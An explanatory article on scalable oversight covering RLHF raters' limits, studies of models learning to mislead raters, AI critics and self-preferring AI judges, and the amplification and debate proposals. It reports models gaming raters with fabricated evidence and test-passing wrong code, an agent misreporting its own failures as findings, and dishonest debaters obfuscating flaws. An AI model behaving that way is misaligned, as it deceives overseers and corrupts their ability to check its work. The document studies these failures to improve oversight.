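# Why scalable oversight researchers say non-expert raters cannot judge advanced AI outputs

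## Human feedback and the argument that raters fall short

AI companies pay raters to judge the outputs of their language models, then train the models partly on those judgments. The raters include crowdworkers, contractors, and specialists such as programmers or physicians. Since the late 2010s, a number of AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Samuel Bowman, have argued that these judgments become unreliable once a task exceeds the rater's competence, and that training on them then rewards outputs that only look right. Their field, scalable oversight, aims to supervise AI systems reliably even when the systems outperform their supervisors.

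Scalable oversight researchers use "non-expert" and "layperson" relative to the task. A cardiologist, for example, is a layperson when judging a cryptographic protocol. Because these researchers expect models to surpass specialists too, the laypeople in their experiments represent everyone, including specialists.

### How verdicts become behaviour

The usual way to train on verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater marks the better one. Once there are enough of these comparisons, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and in the standard version the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

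P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded verdicts. The first model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Researchers use a reward model because people are too slow to rate everything an agent does. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that an agent may need the equivalent of weeks of play to master one Atari game, and no user can give feedback on every move. But according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cheap AI judges of this kind are less precise than the expensive human oversight they replace, and typically weaker than the systems they judge.

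In that 2018 paper the feedback comes from "the user", a single person whose intentions the agent should learn. Actual raters are further from the result. A rater who compares two answers about contract law will probably never sign the contract, and so will never find out which answer was wrong. Labs often find raters through data-labelling companies, which also supply people for research. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, hired the participants for an experiment at the AI company Anthropic through one such firm, Surge AI, which handled their qualification, training and payment.

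### Three kinds of training signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three possible sources of feedback, one of which is human judgement. An algorithmic signal comes from a program, such as one that applies the rules of a game to determine who has won, and no person needs to check the result. A human signal comes from people who demonstrate a task or judge attempts at it. The paper's example is driving "well", which nobody can write down as a formula but which a passenger recognises.

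Christiano and colleagues call their last category of tasks "beyond human". They give the example of designing a transit system, and also list economic policy, scientific discovery and the security of a large computer network. One person cannot perform such a task or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. The results may become clear eventually, as when economists look at several years of growth, but a model that has to wait years for each evaluation learns very slowly. Christiano and colleagues write that, in practice, developers pick a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want.

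The borders between these categories depend on the tools available. Code with a good set of automatic tests has an algorithmic signal for whatever the tests cover and, at best, a human signal for the rest. RLHF is suited to tasks in the middle category, and problems arise when developers apply it to tasks in the last one. Raters still give judgments on those tasks, and the reward model fits those judgments just as readily.

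### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used "scalable oversight" in an earlier sense, for the problem of training an AI when supervisors lack the time to evaluate every example fully. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. If it learns only from visible dirt, it can do well by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes showing the robot its true reward on a small fraction of occasions so that it can learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward. As a first experiment, it suggests doing this for a random 10% of training episodes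 in a simple control task. The proposal assumes that the supervisor would judge correctly given enough time.

Later authors dropped that presumption. Leike and colleagues wanted methods that would still work for agents with superhuman performance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) states that for artificial general intelligence, scalable oversight is a matter of safety rather than human effort, because people will at some point be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. A year later, Bowman and colleagues defined the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They cite the 2016 paper for the term, although that paper's cleaning robot was not expected to know more about cleaning than its owner.

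Both meanings are still in use. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent evaluation alongside the difficulty of judging complex behaviour, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes people, smaller models and groups of imperfect evaluators among the supervisors. The cost problem also remains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both the old and the new definition, and its authors know of no literature on how human oversight could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. They also report no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

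Money helps with only one of the two problems. A lab can pay a competent rater to work more hours, but it cannot hire raters with a skill that nobody has.

### The argument

Put together from these papers, the case against relying on unaided raters runs as follows.

1. RLHF trains a model towards what raters approve.
2. Checking an output is often easier than producing it, but only up to a limit, which depends on the task and on the rater.
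3. Past that limit raters err systematically, not at random: they approve the same kinds of wrong output again and again.
4. Under training, the model moves towards the outputs that benefit from those errors.
5. Better raters move the limit further out without removing it.

Therefore raters need help that grows with the model.

The opening premise is just a description of the procedure, and hardly anyone disputes it. Most of the dispute is about checking and doing.

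### Is checking easier than doing?

Leike and colleagues rest their whole programme on the optimistic half of the second premise, the assumption that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". If that holds, a user can train an agent to do things that the user cannot do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei notes that a Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. He also notes that the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

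Leike and colleagues concede that checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. A bare yes-or-no answer includes no reasoning to check, so checking it amounts to answering the question oneself. They think checking becomes easier again if the user also demands an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. That is plausible for an honest explanation, but if training has shaped the explanation to please the reader, the argument assumes that the reader can still judge it, which is the point in doubt.

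John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, rejects the general rule that checking work is easier than producing it. One of his examples, from the theory of computation, is that anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it halts. Christiano replied that the intuition comes from ordinary delegation and has little to do with such cases. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer who receives a program too complicated to judge can also send it back and ask for a simpler one.

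Wentworth answered that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that penalty either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a flaw is enough for delegating work to AI.

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the objection to everyday purchases. He suggests that if someone picks a random object in their house and researches it in depth, they will usually find that it is worse than it could have been, in ways they never thought to look for when buying it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a flaw that does not affect sales. In the comments, he adds a case closer to AI training, in which a contractor delivers a large piece of C code and the client has to determine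 whether it does the job and whether it has security holes. Unlike whether a page loads, which anyone can check in Wei's Instagram example, a password leak is not visible on the page.

Defenders of the assumption have answered that Wentworth is attacking a different claim. They hold that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy, so a refrigerator's hidden defects count against them only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the defects. This seems right about delegation in general, but it helps RLHF less. RLHF needs raters to judge answers correctly, and they can fail at that even when writing the answers would be harder still.

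Wentworth's objection, if it is sound, strengthens the case against unaided raters, because it implies that they reach their limit sooner. But it also threatens the remedy of giving them help. If people cannot tell good work from bad because they do not know what to look for, they may be no better at telling good help from bad. Christiano's most useful reply is that finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, but confirming one that somebody else points out is usually quite easy. He had looked at entries from a contest for deceptively written C code and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once shown. Jan Leike makes the same point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that people miss many of the bugs in a code base but can much more easily judge whether a bug that a model has flagged is real. Experiments are needed to establish whether laypeople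 can do this, and on which tasks.

### Why more raters do not help

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) classes raters' inability to judge hard tasks as a fundamental problem, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. It considers mistakes caused by haste or inattention tractable.

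Suppose five raters judge an answer independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides (these figures are invented for illustration). The majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 raters, it is right about 98% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this gain in accuracy, which is the reason for collecting several verdicts on the same answer.

Now suppose the answer contains a subtle error that each rater catches only 40% of the time. Adding raters then makes the majority verdict less reliable. A majority of five catches the error about 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15%.

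The overall figures can hide this. If one answer in ten has a subtle error of that sort and the rest are ordinary, a single rater is right 67% of the time and a panel of five about 78%. A lab that tracks only the average will see its quality control improve while its record on subtle errors gets worse. The panel figure also rests on the optimistic assumption that raters make errors independently. Raters who cannot check the substance of an answer must rely on visible features such as fluency or a confident tone, and they all see the same ones. If their errors coincide completely, a panel of five is no more accurate than a single rater.

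None of this proves that raters fall below 50% on hard tasks. If they only guessed, their verdicts would carry no information for training to learn from or exploit. The third premise is an empirical claim that depends on studies of rater errors.

### From errors to exploitation

Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but systematic errors favor the same kind of answer every time. Suppose that, on some kind of question, raters approve 80% of correct answers and 85% of answers that are wrong but polished. Although the raters approve most correct answers, the reward model will score the polished wrong ones higher, and training will make them more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

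Christiano and colleagues treat the effect as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their example is user satisfaction, which is easy to record and may correlate reasonably well with long-term benefit to society. But an agent that maximises it may end up maintaining fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high ratings.

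Hiring better raters may work for a given model, since a programmer catches bugs that a crowdworker misses. But whether a rater is skilled enough depends on the task, and the tasks get harder as models improve. Some tasks are also too large for one person to judge. Even the best transport engineer cannot take in everything that bears on a city's transit system. Bowman and colleagues therefore want oversight techniques that work even where models outperform the best experts. They test candidate techniques on laypeople so that experts can still check the results.

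In practice, only other AI systems can give raters help that improves as the model does. Leike and colleagues propose that agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. Christiano's amplification and Irving's debate are designed for the same purpose. The five premises show at most that raters need such help, not that any of these designs provides it. A developer could also avoid needing such help by training only on tasks with an algorithmic signal, but would then give up much of what people want from AI.

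### Facts and values

The argument concerns whether an output is correct or has the effects claimed for it, not whose values should count. Leike and colleagues use the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to weigh different users against each other, and they treat these as outside their scope. Suppose a model proposes a new bus network and predicts that it will cut the average journey by ten minutes. A layperson may be unable to tell whether the prediction is sound, which is the problem the argument describes. Whether the city should favour bus passengers over drivers is a separate question, on which a transport engineer has no better claim to be heard than any other resident. The two kinds of question can be hard to separate. Christiano and colleagues remark that combining partial answers into a whole usually involves both facts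 and value judgments, so a rater who relies on AI help for the facts may also adopt some of the AI's value judgments.

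## How raters miss errors and how training exploits them

The argument against unaided raters assumes that raters keep approving the same kinds of wrong output when the work is beyond their ability to judge, and that training moves a model towards those outputs. Both premises need experimental support. The main experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used much weaker models than today's, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large the effect is now.

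### Skilled people outside their own field

GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, measures the gap between experts and non-experts. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The non-experts were specialists in other fields, so a general scientific education helped them little.

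GPQA measures how well people answer questions, whereas raters judge existing answers. Seeing a worked solution might help or mislead a layperson. A score near chance also looks more like guessing than a shared bias. The results support the claim that there is a limit to what raters can judge, but they reveal little about the direction of errors beyond it. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that has become a standard test for AI models, is an even poorer guide to the gap between experts and non-experts. It includes only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection itself widens the gap.

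Labs do ask raters to work outside their field. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on new instructions for contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Raters were previously supposed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate, for example in coding or mathematics. Now they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. Google replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure its systems' performance. Laypeople can judge formatting, but even ratings used only for measurement can do harm if developers rely on them to decide which version of a model is better.

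### When approval and correctness part ways

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing raters. To tell the two apart, they kept three quantities separate:

- **Correctness** is whether the output is right according to an answer key or a full set of tests.
- **The human rating** is whether a rater with limited time accepts the output.
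- **The training reward** is the automatic score that stands in for the human rating.

If raters have the same weaknesses as the reward, a model that exploits them gains approval without becoming more correct.

On the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 4,000 words) and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 raters on the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. These raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test inputs. The students earned more for correct verdicts.

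Wen and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters for each task. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem.

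Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose, and raters became worse at their job:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
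| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. The researchers computed this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

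With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Adding raters would not fix this. Suppose five raters independently judge a wrong answer, and each accepts it with the probability in the table. Before training, that probability is 41% and the majority accepts the answer about 33% of the time, so a panel does better than a single rater. After training, the probability rises to 65% and the majority accepts the answer about 77% of the time, so the panel does worse.

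The trained model's arguments help explain the figures. Before training, the model often made up irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, its made-up evidence was more convincing and sometimes included statistics. It also picked fragments of the passage that seemed to fit, and it argued consistently for its choice, with subtler fallacies.

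After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters relied on writing tests instead. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and raters easily found its error because it was in a clearly separate function. The program from after training passed only 26.8% of the full set, but it passed every test the raters wrote.

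The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the reward consisted of simple tests. But that reward agreed with the raters' verdicts almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as raters agreed with each other (0.63). As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

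A developer might not notice the problem. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model.

### Too little time or too little skill?

Raters had three minutes for the reading task, which is not long enough to read 4,000 words. People without a time limit produced the answer key, so ordinary readers can answer the questions given enough time. Because the raters lacked time rather than competence on this task, the study is closer to the 2016 problem of the office-cleaning robot than to the problem of a model that knows more than its supervisors. The study also used small models and had no novice raters to compare with skilled ones.

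The raters in Wen and colleagues' study did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer afterwards (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible individuals cannot account for the result. The researchers also argue that real feedback is often worse than theirs, because much of it comes from anonymous, untrained users who may spend a minute on a comparison. They concede that they did not vary the raters' ability and that doing so might change the results.

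The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot by itself explain why the raters got worse. The study is therefore good evidence that training can exploit a weakness in raters, but much weaker evidence that the weakness is a lack of competence.

### Fifty minutes per review

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI gave raters far more time. The raters were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes to review a piece of code, and could run it and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

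To measure what reviewers miss, the researchers needed code with known faults. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had just caught it in review. The contractors also tested each bug on a critic model, which points out errors in another model's output. The researchers told them to use bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

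Reviewers working alone missed many of these bugs. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 that the team had trained with RLHF, both caught substantially more. McAleese and colleagues give three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked knowledge of, for example, a particular Python library, and some bugs were just hard to spot. The second cause, missing knowledge, is the clearest case of a lack of competence. The reviewers may have commented less partly for lack of effort, and a lab could pay for more. The researchers also think some people could surely have beaten the models.

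The team then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it is not the share of bad answers among all those marked "flawless". Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that raters had given top marks.

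### The critic, the reviewer and the two together

A critic is useful only if people can tell the real errors it finds from its false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, a program should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's location begins with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A reviewer might well overlook this but could easily confirm it after reading the comment, since "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir". In the same review, CriticGPT overstated the severity of other issues, so the reader still had to judge how serious they were.

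Contractors also compared critiques of code containing naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had caught. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. They preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone in 60.4%. The paper's abstract reports the preference over human critiques as 63%, and OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports the same rounded figure for the preference over ChatGPT's.

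Overall preference mixes several qualities, so the separate ratings are more informative. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Including a person helped by reducing CriticGPT's invented bugs and trivial complaints, though the joint critiques still had more of them than those of people working alone. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own, which partly supports Christiano's view that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. But people did not filter out every false alarm, and OpenAI acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after reading about a bug that does not exist.

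The critic helped little on harder problems. In a separate experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their accuracy, because it could not spot the bugs either. McAleese and colleagues suspect that finding the solutions had taken far more computation than the critic used to check them. Today's critics are much stronger, but so are the models whose work they check.

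### Are AI judges reliable now?

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training a model on critic-assisted ratings improves it. They warn that AI critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. Researchers have since documented one such bias in AI judges, which tend to rate their own outputs more highly.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. To account for differences in answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average and by almost three places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the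 names slightly weakened the effect, so hiding them does not remove the bias. The models may be responding to a familiar style or a preferred kind of evidence.

Self-preference matters for oversight because a critic may be closely related to the model it checks. CriticGPT, for instance, started from the same checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT used in the experiments. More capable models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

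An AI judge's preference for its own answers shows bias, but not how often its verdicts are wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers from four AI systems to questions in the physicians' own specialties, then gave the same pairs to three AI judges. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others. On a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47 on average, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27, and GPT-5.5, which markedly favoured its own answers, scored −0.20. Pooling the verdicts of several models did not solve the problem, as the pooled verdicts scored −0.07.

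These scores are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping two adjacent systems changes the score for that ranking by a third of a point. The physicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard. They submitted them after a median of about two minutes, and their agreement with one another was modest after correction for chance. OpenEvidence, whose tool they rated highest, ran the survey. The study is better evidence that AI judges cannot simply replace specialists than that the specialists were right whenever they disagreed with the AI judges.

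The research group Epoch AI has tested how well models do tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A rater who knew nothing about such limits would have had little reason to doubt this finding.

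## How amplification and debate are meant to help a weak judge

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways for a person to supervise work that the person could not judge alone. In amplification, the person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for copies of an AI model to answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the person picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

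### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Suppose someone asks for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H asks X a subquestion, perhaps about a single component, reads the answer, and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an overall answer without having read the whole document. The researchers then train X to give H's overall answer directly. In the next round, H consults the improved X.

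The model X starts out answering at random, so at first the human H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. X learns those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, X learns these answers too, and the process repeats. At each stage, H with several copies of X should do somewhat better than X alone, so X has something to learn from. Because H's time is limited, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data.

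The process needs no answer key, so in principle it could work for tasks beyond human judgement. But it also has no outside check, so if H overlooks an error in a subanswer, the error enters the overall answer and X learns it.

Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy tasks with known answers:

- finding where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items
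- working out the value of one variable in a chain of 64 assignments
- adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

The shuffling task shows how splitting can work. To find where an item lands after 64 shuffles, one can ask where it lands after 32, and then where an item in that position lands after another 32.

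X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, whereas the other models needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, played the role of H, so the experiments show only that the training loop can work when the splits are good. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks.

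### Debate

In debate, two AI systems answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which system made the most useful true statement. Training rewards each system for winning. Nobody tells either system to lie, and both may give the same answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters expect to be decisive, not a full comparison of the two places.

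Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should lead to it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. Debate also requires less of the judge than amplification, where H has to think of the right subquestions. A debate judge can rely on the opposing debater, who may be far more capable than the judge, to find the weak point in an argument.

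### How far a weak judge could get in theory

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time or memory needed to answer them. They replace the judge with a fast procedure, H, that takes a statement and outputs true or false. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

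| Condition for a "yes" | What happens | Questions this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| H(q) | The judge answers question q alone | P: a computer can find the answer fast |
| There is an x such that H(q, x) | One system supplies x, such as a proof, and the judge checks it | NP: a fast check can confirm a "yes" once someone supplies the proof |
| There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) | An opponent also looks for an objection y that defeats x | A wider class, one step above NP |
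| The moves x, y, x′, y′ and so on alternate | The debate may run longer for longer questions | PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with limited memory, however long it takes |

RLHF corresponds to the second row, because a rater judges an answer from a single system. The judge is no more capable in the last row than in the first. The last row covers harder problems because of the debaters, which the analogy assumes have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

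For example, suppose Alice claims in such a debate that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
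|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 primes | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 prime | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each step and then tests whether 9 is prime. Alice loses because 9 equals 3 × 3. If she had said six and counted correctly throughout, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. A range of about a million numbers would take 20 splits, and the judge would still test only one number.

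Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, one player argued for the true digit and a second player argued for a false one, which it had to name in advance. Each player revealed three pixels, and the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. When the second player did not have to name a digit in advance, accuracy was 74.4%.

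The result shows that pixels chosen by opponents can be more informative than random ones. But a classifier is a poor substitute for a human judge, who may have opinions about the answer and can be swayed by rhetoric. The rules also prevented both players from lying about a pixel, whereas debaters arguing in ordinary language can misdescribe the evidence.

### Arguments that do not split cleanly

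Many real considerations cannot be added together the way counts of primes can. Irving and colleagues say that narrowing down a dispute works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but that they do not know whether it works in general. They suggest that one debater summarise the balance of evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. The judge must then know how to weigh that kind of evidence, which may itself take expertise.

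Splitting a problem can also be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues reply that amplification splits problems only to produce training data, so the trained model can solve the task in another way. That answers the efficiency concern, but someone still has to find splits that lead to correct answers.

A more serious problem emerged when people debated physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument for a false conclusion without either side knowing where the flaw is. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater keeps adding plausible subclaims, each with about an even chance of being false if the main claim is false. After enough of these, some are probably wrong, but the debater need not know which.

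In the prime-counting example, Bob always knew which half Alice had miscounted, but Barnes and Christiano give a case where he would not. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, has no smaller factors. She splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above X. Bob may be able to prove that factors exist, but he would have to locate one to say which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might recognize this trick because factoring is known to be hard. They found no comparable clue in the physics debates.

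Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The honest opponent can say only that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about an equally long argument that is correct. In both cases, every step the judge checks will probably seem sound. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither, and that the problem may also limit amplification.

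*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice must then pick one of his figures and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can assign low probabilities to her subclaims, and she cannot reliably show which figure is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob, using computing effort comparable to Alice's, can win on average when she is dishonest.

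This puts honest provers with delicate arguments at a disadvantage. If a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance. At 99% each, it has about a 37% chance. A judge can hardly tell 99% from 99.9%, so the conclusion depends on a difference that nobody can assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable, and under their rules an unstable argument loses even if it is correct. An honest prover therefore needs at least one stable argument for the same conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers later found and fixed it.

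### Tests with human judges

An honest debater may also lose because the judge already believes the lie. Irving and colleagues point to belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or training them, but say experiments are needed to show whether people judge debates well enough.

Early results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

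Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. Their debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story that the judge could not see, then argued for two opposing answers to a question about it. They could quote short passages from the story. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a rater has only the model's own account to judge by.

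Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In consultancy, dishonest experts fooled them 40% of the time, often because nobody pointed out the evidence the expert had left out. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was poor at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that skill makes debaters more helpful to the judge and consultants more misleading, though the human and GPT-4 experts also differed in other ways.

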